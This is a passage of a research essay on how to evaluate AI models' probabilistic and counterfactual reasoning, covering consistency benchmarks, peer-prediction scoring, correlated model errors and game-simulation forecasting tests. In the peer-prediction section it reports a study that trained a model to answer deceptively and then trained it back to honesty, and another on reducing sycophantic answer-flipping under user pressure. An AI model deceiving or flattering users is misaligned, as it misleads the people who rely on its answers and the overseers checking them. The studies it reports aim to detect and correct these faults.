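### Consistency on questions that never resolve

Those forecasting questions all eventually have outcomes, but many philosophical questions never will. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents ACCoRD, a test on conceptual questions that makes up a fifth of the index. Separate instances of a model give probabilities or rank preferences, and the test checks whether their answers are consistent. For example, a model should not give "moral facts exist and people can discover them" a higher probability than "moral facts exist".

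Models wrote close to 14,000 of these constraints, of 18 types, and an automated checker screened them. The researchers then checked and approved 567 by hand, about 4 per cent, and the index uses only those. Checking matters because a faulty constraint penalises a coherent model. If A does not actually imply B, a model can be right to give A the higher probability.

On ACCoRD, a score of 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to perfect consistency. In August 2026 the highest-scoring models were still well below 100, and Cooper and colleagues were very unsure when models would approach it. They consider a model's inconsistency on a set of questions good evidence that people shouldn't trust its reasoning on those questions by default. Consistency doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, since a model's answers could follow a bad theory of ethics with perfect consistency.

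### Coherent but useless

A forecaster can be coherent and wrong about everything. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150 per cent. No Dutch book exists against that forecaster, because there is a possible world in which all the forecasts are true.

A model can also score well by answering 0.5 to every question. Paleka and colleagues note that this passes the checks on negation, on wording and on averaging over B and not-B. Applying the other formulas shows that it passes seven of the ten checks in total (see the last column of the table). The three it fails are the ones whose arbitrage scores tracked accuracy best on the news questions. A model can easily pass even those by treating each simple event as an independent coin toss, giving 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B, 0.25 to both happening and 0.75 to at least one happening.

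Extreme answers can hide incoherence too. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, studied a Qwen model's confidence in its answers to two-part factual questions. Once it has the answer to the first part, the model should be at least as confident about the second part as about the whole question. When asked directly for its confidence, it broke this rule only 4.9 per cent of the time, because it almost always claimed to be nearly certain, and near-certainty about each part is consistent with near-certainty about the whole. The researchers also estimated its confidence by asking each question 16 times and counting how often the answers agreed, and by that measure it broke the rule on 31 per cent of questions.

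A model can also avoid contradiction by not committing to an answer. *Coherence Under Commitment* adds the probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation, and treats a low total as a sign that the model has withheld judgement. The score also needs to account for refusals, because GPT-4 declined to answer 18 per cent of ACCoRD's items in full.

A coherence score therefore needs to be paired with a score for informativeness. Where answers are known, Matta and colleagues use discrimination, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one. A model that always gives the same confidence scores 0.5, however well calibrated it is. The Qwen model's directly stated confidences scored only 0.56, while the estimates from repeated answers scored 0.83.

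Counterfactuals have no correct answers to sort in this way, but an evaluator can write pairs of questions that differ in one important fact. In one version both of Princip's shots miss, and in the other a shot kills Sophie. Vienna has a stronger grievance in the second, so war should be more likely there. Suppose a model's probability moves in the expected direction on 15 of 20 such pairs, in the wrong direction on 2, and not at all on 3. The model scores (15 − 2) / 20 = 0.65, while the coin-toss model scores 0. The size of each move doesn't count, so exaggerating doesn't raise the score.

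This method is a suggestion that still needs testing. Its weak point is that the expected direction comes from human judgement, so evaluators should use only pairs for which rival schools of historians agree on the direction. They can then set a minimum score for informativeness and compare coherence only among the models that reach it. If they added the two scores together, the coin-toss model could offset its low informativeness with a perfect coherence score.

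### What "probably" commits an answer to

Many answers contain no numbers to check. A writer may claim that general war "might well" have come and later that Europe "might well" have avoided it, and both claims are true at any probability near 0.5. "Probably" is more specific but still loose. If it means anything above 0.5, five steps that are each "probable" given the earlier ones have a joint probability anywhere from 0.03 to almost 1. Even two independent events that each have a probability of 0.7 occur together with a probability of only 0.49, so the pair is not "probable". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) built a test of how well models reason with words such as "probably", "might" and "must" in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*.

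The simplest remedy is to ask for numbers. The grader copies each hedged claim, makes its event specific, and asks the model for a probability in a new session that repeats the antecedent. The grader has to specify the event first because a probability for "a serious crisis" is no clearer than the phrase itself.

Separate sessions matter because a model that sees all the questions together can make its numbers match. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 events in one query, its incoherence almost vanished. The request should also leave out the user's feelings and any irrelevant numbers. A note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" made the model's answers much less coherent, and even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a measurable effect.

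The grader can then compare each number with the original wording. The cut-offs below are conventions, and an evaluator should fix them before reading any answers:

| Wording | Weakest reasonable reading |
|---|---|
| "might", "could" | Above 0 |
| "probably", "likely" | Above 0.5 |
| "almost certainly" | Above 0.9 |
| "would have", with no hedge | Above 0.95 |

An answer overstates its case if it says Germany "would have fought" but the model gives that claim a probability of 0.6 when asked. A grader who has only the text can still find plain contradictions, such as "probably war" on one page and "probably peace" on the next, even when reading each phrase in its weakest sense.

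A model may reasonably give a range instead of a single figure. The grader can accept ranges if at least one coherent set of numbers fits inside them. Suppose the model in the betting example had given 0.25 to 0.40 for war with Serbia, 0.20 to 0.35 for war with Italy, and 0.60 to 0.75 for either. The repaired figures of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.65 fall within those ranges, so the answer passes. Ranges of 0 to 1 would always pass, so answers with wide ranges should lose marks for informativeness.

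Models can turn words into numbers and stay nearly coherent. Some of Potash's inspection logs described the symptoms of each fault only in words such as "usually", and six of the seven models still gave nearly coherent answers about them. The larger gaps appeared when a model had to combine several uncertain claims. People also give incoherent probabilities when an outcome is split into parts. In a long answer, the grader should therefore start by asking for numbers where the conclusion combines several hedged claims.

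## Scoring answers against other forecasters' predictions

An AI model's probabilities can be perfectly consistent with one another and still be far from any that a well-informed forecaster would give, so an evaluator can also compare them with other forecasters' probabilities. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) bases a prize contest on this comparison. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, splits them into groups that cannot communicate, and pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

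Suppose the other group's median probability of a general war by the end of 1916, if both of Princip's shots had missed, is 25 per cent. A forecast of 30 per cent has a squared gap from the median of 0.05² = 0.0025, and a forecast of 60 per cent has one of 0.35² = 0.1225, so the first scores better. This calculation does not require knowing what would have happened. The paper proposes the method for counterfactual history and the far future, but its own trials covered neither.

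### Why matching others could reward honest work

The paper explains the incentives with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They all win a prize if their three answers match, and nobody wins otherwise.

If all three answer 0, they are in equilibrium because nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. If Anna switched to 500 million, she would no longer match the others and would lose the prize. The same is true when all three answer 100 million or all three answer 500 million, so the prize alone does not favour hard work.

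Karger and colleagues add four assumptions to remove the two lazy equilibria:

- Anna always does the serious modelling and reports the result.
- Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster does this, though they need not know who.
- The prize is large enough to be worth the effort.
- Everyone believes that all those who do the modelling will reach the same answer.

Bob and Charlie can now win only by answering 500 million, and they can find that number only by doing the work.

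The last assumption is the hardest to meet for historical questions. Levy and Lebow both studied the Sarajevo question closely and reached opposite conclusions, so even a hard-working Bob would not know which of them to match. The argument also doesn't show that 500 million is correct, because all three would still match and collect the prize if serious modelling always overstated deaths tenfold.

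The paper's more general model has the same limit. It assumes that each forecaster's research gives an estimate that is right on average, with errors independent of everyone else's. A forecaster's best guess about the truth is then also their best guess about the others' average, so they can expect the best score by reporting it honestly. If everyone's research is biased in the same direction, honest forecasters still expect the best score, but the average is wrong.

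### Study 1: does it cost accuracy?

In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on ten questions whose answers would be known on 30 June, including the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned members of the public to three groups and analysed 1,284 of them after exclusions. One group competed for prizes based on the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. A second group competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The third group, the control, entered a random draw for prizes.

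The main measure was the squared error of each person's middle estimate. A second measure used all five estimates that people gave for each question, ranging from one with a 5 per cent chance of being too high to one with a 95 per cent chance. The figures below are medians, measured in standard deviations from the control group's mean, and lower figures are better.

| Group | People | Main measure | All five estimates |
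|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring and the Brier score did equally well (p = 0.40), and both beat the control. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on the second measure (p = 0.03). The main measure is the better guide because the second favours narrow ranges. A forecaster would minimise the expected error on the second measure by giving the same number five times.

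However, Study 1 did not test the hardest part of the method, which is keeping forecasts accurate when no outcome will ever be known. Its superforecasters were themselves competing to predict real outcomes, which tied the whole contest to those outcomes. On a question that never resolves, the panel would have only other forecasters' predictions to match.

### Study 2: ranking 13 pandemic policies

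The second study did use two groups that predicted each other's estimates. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19, first with no sudden policy change and then under each of 13 policies, two of which were bundles of measures. The questions specified that each policy was adopted immediately with all else equal, which avoids the mask-mandate confusion described earlier.

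The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Both teams' forecasts together put a bundle of mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order first, with 48,000 fewer deaths. The three parts add up to 64,750 when forecast separately, so the forecasters expected them to overlap. Karger and colleagues then compared the ranking with later research:

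| Policy | Predicted fall in 2020 deaths | Later research |
|---|---|---|
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | Weak evidence of benefit in several studies |
| Mask mandate | 20,750 | Strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities |
| Closing schools | 15,000 | Probably did less than strict mask rules |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | Among the weakest evidence of benefit |
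| Ban on gatherings over 50 | 7,500 | Limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures |

Most of the ranking held up. The main exception was the stay-at-home order, and the researchers reply that their version was stricter than most American orders. These checks are loose because the later studies defined the policies differently and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

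The forecasts of total deaths did much worse. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the country reported almost 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but deaths had reached nearly 317,000 by late September, above the forecasters' 95th-percentile estimate of 300,000. Two independent teams of excellent forecasters agreed closely on which policies would help most, but their combined forecasts of deaths were far too low.

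### What could go wrong, and the authors' replies

Karger and colleagues discuss four ways forecasters might depart from honest effort. In one, a forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic may adjust her own answer to match. They reply that expecting bias in the others is a losing strategy if everyone in the contest has a strong record. This argument works better for elections than for counterfactuals, because nobody has a record on counterfactuals.

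A forecaster may also ignore useful information that the other group probably lacks, such as an untranslated article. The proposed remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 per cent. With a dozen opponents, as in Study 2, that chance is 0.9¹², or 28 per cent.

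The authors suggest discouraging laziness by recruiting people who care about their reputations, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and having outside judges grade the written reasons. They suggest discouraging cheating, in which friends on opposite teams agree on their answers, by making teams anonymous, monitoring them, and scoring each person against several groups or against randomly chosen opponents.

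Afterwards, 19 of the Study 2 forecasters completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though they estimated that the difference averaged only 15 per cent. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Sharing information within a team helps with the untranslated article, but it also lets everyone copy the team's median.

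### Paying for surprising agreement

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't reward simple matching. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the respondents predicted. For someone who gives answer k, the score is:

score = log(xₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ xⱼ log(yⱼ / xⱼ)

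Here x is the actual share of respondents giving each answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predicted shares, y is the respondent's own prediction, and α is a weight, often 1. The first part rewards answers that are more common than predicted, and the second penalises inaccurate predictions.

Suppose 30 per cent of historians say that war would have come by 1916, and everyone had predicted that 20 per cent would. With natural logarithms, the first part of the score is log(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41 for those who said yes and log(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13 for those who said no. The second part subtracts 0.03 from everyone's score. The minority answer scores higher because it was more popular than predicted.

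Under this rule, respondents can expect to score best by answering honestly, because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who believes war was coming will expect more "yes" answers than a sceptic does, and so will expect "yes" to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. The argument requires a large group and a common prior, meaning that all respondents would expect the same spread of opinion if they set their own view aside. Rival schools of historians may well not share a prior, and even if they do, the score rewards them for reporting what they believe, which can be false.

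### Using these methods on AI models

Both methods belong to a family called peer prediction, which scores people by how their answers relate to other people's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. If reading Anna's answer raises the expert's probability for Bob's from 0.2 to 0.5, Anna scores log(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.92. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores.

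The team first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then used peer-prediction scores to train it back towards honesty. Using an expert with only 135 million parameters recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. In separate tests, judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold.

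All the questions had known answers, which the researchers used only to check the results. Their proofs assume either a common prior or a large, varied pool of models, and the researchers leave collusion as an open problem. The deceptive models had been told or trained to deceive. A mistake that most of the models sincerely share is different, because stating it does help the expert predict the other models' answers.

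Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Bayesian truth serum to train a small model not to change its answers to please users. The training used no correct answers. They sampled 64 responses to each true-or-false question and treated each response as a separate respondent. After training, the share of test answers that flipped under user pressure fell from 23 to 4 per cent, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent.

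Mytsyk and colleagues say the method recovers the model's own belief, which may be wrong. If all 64 responses agree and predict that agreement with full confidence, they score zero. This is a sensible safeguard because the responses all come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Different models share many mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent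 of the questions. Yet a majority vote of the 15 scored only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

By a standard formula, n models whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

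*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 resolved forecasting questions. This overstates how similar the models' forecasts are, because each error is a probability minus the same outcome, so errors can be correlated even when forecasts are not. If half the events happen, two forecasters who independently pick probabilities uniformly at random have errors correlated at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75. Better evidence of a common fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

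Newer models also make similar forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best way to combine five forecasts on 113 questions from Metaculus. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that dropping either from the best combination lowered its score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but dropping it lowered the score by about 1.7 points because its forecasts differed more from the rest. The best combination was chosen and scored on the same questions, so the exact gains may not carry over to others.

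The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. If two models give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 to an event that happens, their squared errors average 0.10. The variance is 0.01, so the combined forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. If both models had given 0.7, combining them would not have reduced the error.

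### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between models supports a claim only to the extent that they are more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim: p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

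Two invented models each accept 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, and the same formula applies to both kinds of claim. The last column is for a claim that starts out as likely to be true as false.

| The two models | Both accept a true claim | Both accept a false claim | Probability the claim is true if both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.81 | 0.04 | 95% |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.12 | 88% |
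| Identical copies | 0.90 | 0.20 | 82% |

One model's acceptance alone would also give 82 per cent, so the identical copy adds nothing.

Choosing models from different developers does little to stop them from making the same mistakes. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the different-family pairs accepted the same false claim nearly as often (8.9 per cent of the time against 9.8), and slightly more often when the activity was read another way. How often two models share an error depends as much on their individual error rates as on the correlation between their errors.

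The paper also describes a check that needs no answer key. An evaluator asks two models, in separate sessions, about a claim and its opposite, such as "war would have come by 1916" and "war would not have come by 1916". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Once the effect of a general tendency to say yes was removed, the check caught 30 to 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It cannot catch a shared error when both models consistently accept the same false claim and reject its opposite.

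For counterfactuals, an evaluator should first measure how correlated the models' errors are on similar questions that do have answers, and assume that the correlation carries over. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends also reporting how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps and how varied the models are. If two models both give 60 per cent after reading the same chapter on German war plans, their answers count as roughly one opinion. A third model that reaches 60 per cent from Russian railway and army records adds information. A panel of human forecasters with good records is a safer target than a panel of models, because a model can score well against closely related models just by resembling them.

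Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If one model gives 25 per cent and another gives 65 per cent for the same fully specified question, at least one is wrong, and the evaluator knows to examine that question more closely.

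## Testing judgment in worlds where the outcome can be known

An evaluator can check answers to counterfactual questions about a computer game, unlike questions about Sarajevo in 1914, because the game can be rerun. The evaluator saves the game at some turn, changes one thing, lets it play on and compares the AI's answer with what happens.

An evaluator can use such questions to test a forecaster or a grading method. To test a grading method, the evaluator grades answers about the altered game without looking at the outcome, then checks whether the answers with high marks were more accurate. In both cases, the evaluator still has to ask whether a result from the game holds for history.

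### FOCUS, an intelligence agency's tournament

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tried this with people. After an intelligence failure, reviewers often conclude that analysts would have avoided it by double-checking their assumptions. That is a counterfactual claim, and IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* says that little research had measured whether such claims are accurate. The agency circulated a draft call for proposals in October 2017. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA* reports that the agency wanted methods that guide people step by step through counterfactual reasoning.

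Philip Tetlock, who led one of the competing teams, described the contest to 80,000 Hours in June 2019. His forecasters read a "world report" on a finished match of the strategy game Civilization V, in which computer programs had played all the civilisations. They then forecast what would have happened if something had been different at, say, turn 100. IARPA barred machine learning and did not let the teams run altered games themselves, so they had a single history to study, as real analysts do. Some experts on the game forecast badly, while some people who knew little about it did reasonably well with simple statistical rules. Tetlock had expected good players to forecast well.

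Another team published a result from five other simulations. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, describe a procedure called IMPACT, in which teams of three spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions about three altered scenarios. Each member studied the factual record and similar past cases, drew up a causal model with at least five factors, made a forecast, discussed disagreements with the team and then revised the forecast. The researchers compared ways of combining the members' forecasts with a plain average:

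| How the team's forecasts were combined | Change in error (minus is better) |
|---|---|
| Using each member's earlier forecasts as well as the final one | −0.0066 |
| By how closely members followed the procedure | −0.0052 |
| By scores on tests of numeracy and reflection | −0.0023 |
| By members' confidence in themselves | −0.0009 |
| By accuracy about the factual outcome | +0.0019 |
| By teammates' confidence in them | +0.0034 |

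The best method counts each person's successive forecasts as if they came from different people, so a member who first gave an outcome 40 per cent and later 60 contributes both numbers. Widmer and colleagues point out that members had done most of their analysis before the first forecast, which may explain why including it helps even though people should forecast better after more thought.

Two other rows matter more to a grader. Giving more weight to people who followed the procedure helped, which is weak evidence that visible features of someone's reasoning can indicate accuracy on counterfactuals. It did not help to give more weight to people who were accurate about the real outcome, which counts against judging counterfactual skill by a record on factual questions. All the differences are tiny and have no margins of error, so neither finding is firm.

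No full evaluation of FOCUS appears to be public. IARPA says hundreds of people made predictions and that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell which team's method worked best, or by how much.

### ForecastBench-Sim

In *ForecastBench-Sim* (June 2026), Lee, Merrill and Karger put AI models in the forecasters' place, using Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. They stopped 11 games at turn 60 and wrote a report on each, with tables of every civilisation's cities, treasury, technology and so on. The models then answered 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, covering turns 90 to 270.

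The paper compares nine models from 2025 in detail. Their average Brier scores on the yes-or-no questions ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answering 0.5 every time, without using the report, would have scored 0.25, which is better than the weakest model. Much of the difficulty came from forecasting further ahead, since the nine models averaged 0.205 at 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210. They had no trouble reading the reports, because every model scored below 0.032 on questions about turn 60 itself. People may find the task no easier, since in a small pilot the average forecast of ten volunteers did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

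For the "what if" questions, the researchers copied a saved game and either switched one civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. They let the altered game run, then checked whether telling a model about the change brought its forecast closer to that game's outcome. On average, it did for all nine models, with gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

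A model might shift its forecast just because a question contains the word "if". To check, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo, a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, against 0.169 with no condition. With the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. This shows that the model was responding to the change of government rather than the conditional wording, but its forecasts for the republic were far worse than answering 0.5 every time, which would score 0.25.

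A model's forecast can improve and still be poor. Suppose an event happens in the altered game, and a model gave it a probability of 0.3 before being told of the change and 0.4 afterwards. Its squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.36, which is still high. Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations, and two small changes to one game are too few to measure causal judgment in general.

Across 30 models, the Freeciv scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench, a test that uses real events. The correlation was 0.63 for questions 30 turns ahead, fell to 0.17 at 150 turns and rose to 0.48 at 210.

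### A thousand replays of the same moment

In the June version, each question had one outcome, from one continuation of the game, so an overconfident forecast could beat a calibrated one by luck. The November version, by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), fixes this by replaying each saved moment 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happens in 700 replays, its probability is about 0.70. A forecast of 0.7 then has an error of zero, and a forecast of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.04, whatever happened in any one replay. Evaluators can therefore check a single stated probability, which they can't do for real historical events.

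The team ran 24 models, including Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly at their lowest reasoning settings. Besides Freeciv, they used Micropolis, the open-source release of the original SimCity, and Starsim, which simulates epidemics.

In Micropolis, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate calculated from other simulated cities on questions with true probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent. But no model beat the base rate in Freeciv, where its average squared error was 0.074 and the best model's was 0.103. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the base rate drew on other games they had not seen, but it supports the standard that an answer about 1914 should start from comparable cases.

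Starsim came closest to a causal counterfactual. Each model read a report on day 20 of an epidemic in a population of 5,000, then forecast new infections by days 40 and 60 if 25, 50 or 90 per cent of people were vaccinated on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a simple baseline that ignored the vaccine. But when forecasting the epidemic without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used values from the same report, so the report contained enough information for better forecasts than most models made. The vaccine scores also combine skill at forecasting the epidemic with skill at judging the vaccine's effect.

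In a further Freeciv test, the researchers told the models one true fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilisation had lost three cities, and asked the question again. This tests the conditional reading. When the fact shifted the true probability by more than 5 points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and their accuracy across all the questions did not improve on average. An evaluator who scores paired Sarajevo questions only by the direction of the change would miss errors in its size.

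### Questions about past events

An evaluator can avoid the artificiality of games by asking a model about real events that happened after its training data ends, and can grade the answers at once. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, assembled 1,417 questions written in October 2025 and resolved by December. The models searched a frozen store of about 15 million documents instead of the live web. Of the four models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score (0.131) and Grok 4.20 the worst (0.165), although Grok was the best calibrated.

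Experienced human forecasters then read the reasoning behind 130 of Opus 4.6's worst forecasts and found serious strategic errors in 24. A common error was misjudging whether leaders would do what they said. For example, a Nigerian university union announced that the next phase of its strike would be total, with "no going back", and Opus put the probability of a long strike at 72 per cent. But the union had left the decision open at the same press conference, and no such strike took place. Answers about 1914 depend on similar judgments, such as whether German generals who talked of fighting soon would have done so.

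These tests fail if the model has already learned the outcome. Liptay and colleagues had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7, whose training ran to January 2026, after it showed knowledge of the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe subtler leaks:

- The choice of questions can reveal answers. In 2025, a question with a known outcome about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 had to resolve "no", because she would have turned 100 only in 2026. At least 3.8 per cent of one set of questions and 10 per cent of another were open to this kind of deduction.
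- Search engines rank old pages with later knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only with COVID-19.
- A model's stated cutoff date can be wrong. GPT-4o denied knowing of a meeting in November 2023, but gave its date when told that its knowledge ran to that month.

They suggest remedies such as using only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed, and leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. Even a clean test of this kind covers only what happened, so it can show how well a model forecast a strike in Nigeria but not how well it would judge the same dispute under a different union president.

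### Models that have read only old text

Every ordinary model has learned from its training data how events as old as those of 1914 turned out, and telling it to forget does not seem to work. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, and a program trained to date prose mostly placed the results in the twenty-first century. Further training on period passages produced text that passed the program's test but did not reliably fool expert readers. Asked to pick the genuine passage out of four, the readers chose correctly 56 per cent of the time and chose the specially trained model's version 30 per cent of the time.

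The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did this with English writing from 1700 to 1913, and trained the model to follow instructions using answers built from the words of period documents. They tested it on descriptions of 2,344 historical events. The model assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913 than to those of earlier events, while a modern model's probabilities changed little with the date of the event.

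Keeping later knowledge out of a model is difficult. Luo and colleagues report that another team's model, with a cutoff of 1930, could name the US president of 1936. Period models are also weak. The 1913 model got 43 per cent of a set of easy school science questions right, against 77 per cent for a smaller modern model. Because of this weakness, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), which trains models on text up to more recent dates, treats their accuracy as a conservative lower limit on what was predictable at the time.

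A better period model than those available now might help estimate how likely a general war looked before Princip shot Franz Ferdinand. An evaluator could compare that estimate with a modern model's to see how much the modern one is affected by hindsight. Neither model could establish what would have happened if Princip had missed. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish text from before 1918, mentions a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, which would let an evaluator track how such probability estimates change over time. This use is a suggestion, and current period models are too weak to make it practical for now.

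### From the game to history

Tetlock called the step from the game to the real world "the really big question". He thought the two were similar in that many causes interact, some moves can't be undone, and chance plays a part.

The differences are at least as important. Freeciv has fixed rules, and its computer opponents follow rules too. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at the game may therefore not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries. The code also lists every government, treaty and technology that can exist in the game, while nobody in 1914 had such a list. Models have probably read about the rules in training as well. An answer about 1916 may be wrong because its author overlooked a possibility, and a closed game is a poor test of the ability to think of possibilities nobody has listed.

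One way to measure transfer is to compare rankings. In the November run, the models' combined scores on the three simulators had rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.86 with two leaderboards for real-world forecasting, and 0.37 with ForecastBench. Because strong models do well at most things, the researchers adjusted for general capability. The correlations were then 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none was clearly different from zero. A high rank in a simulation may therefore be little evidence of forecasting skill beyond general capability.

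Specific faults give better evidence. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) asked models for a range of values instead of a yes or no. When forecasting 210 turns ahead in Freeciv, more capable models gave worse ranges (a rank correlation of −0.42 between capability and accuracy), because they expected fast growth to continue and set the top of the range too high. The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19 cases, house prices before the 2008 crash, hyperinflation and measles. It disappeared in an artificial series with steady growth, even when a crash followed. When the researchers converted the same forecasts into yes-or-no form, the more capable models looked better again, so a Brier score alone would have hidden the fault.

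The November paper describes the measles error differently. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time, but at 20 weeks ahead they did so 82 per cent of the time, which suggests the upper estimates were usually too low. Both findings can be true of the same records, because a count of misses weights every miss equally, while a few enormous overestimates can account for most of an average error. Together, the findings make it risky to correct a model's forecasts by a simple rule such as "raise the upper estimate".

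### Which claims about calibration these tests support

Suppose that when a model gives an event in altered Freeciv games an 80 per cent chance, the event happens in 60 per cent of replays. (These figures are invented.) An evaluator can say that the model is overconfident about such games when it reads such reports. The November results are evidence against applying the same correction to history, for example by cutting the model's 80 per cent for a war by 1916 to 60, because the errors differed even between two games. In the middle range of probabilities, every model's forecasts were too low on average in Freeciv, while in Micropolis some models' forecasts were too high and others' were too low.

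Every model gave rare events too high a probability in both games, so this fault is more likely to transfer. In Micropolis, average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 per cent for events with an average probability of 1.5 per cent. Selection explains some of that gap, because the researchers chose these questions for the rarity of the events, which the models could not know. The gap also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. In a trial with eight models, forecasts for rare events were 15 percentage points too high when each question came alone and 7 points too high when 50 came together. GPT-5 Mini answered 24.5 per cent of the questions it saw alone with exactly 0.65, a number the prompt had used to illustrate the format. Evaluators should therefore measure calibration with the same prompt they will use for the counterfactual questions.

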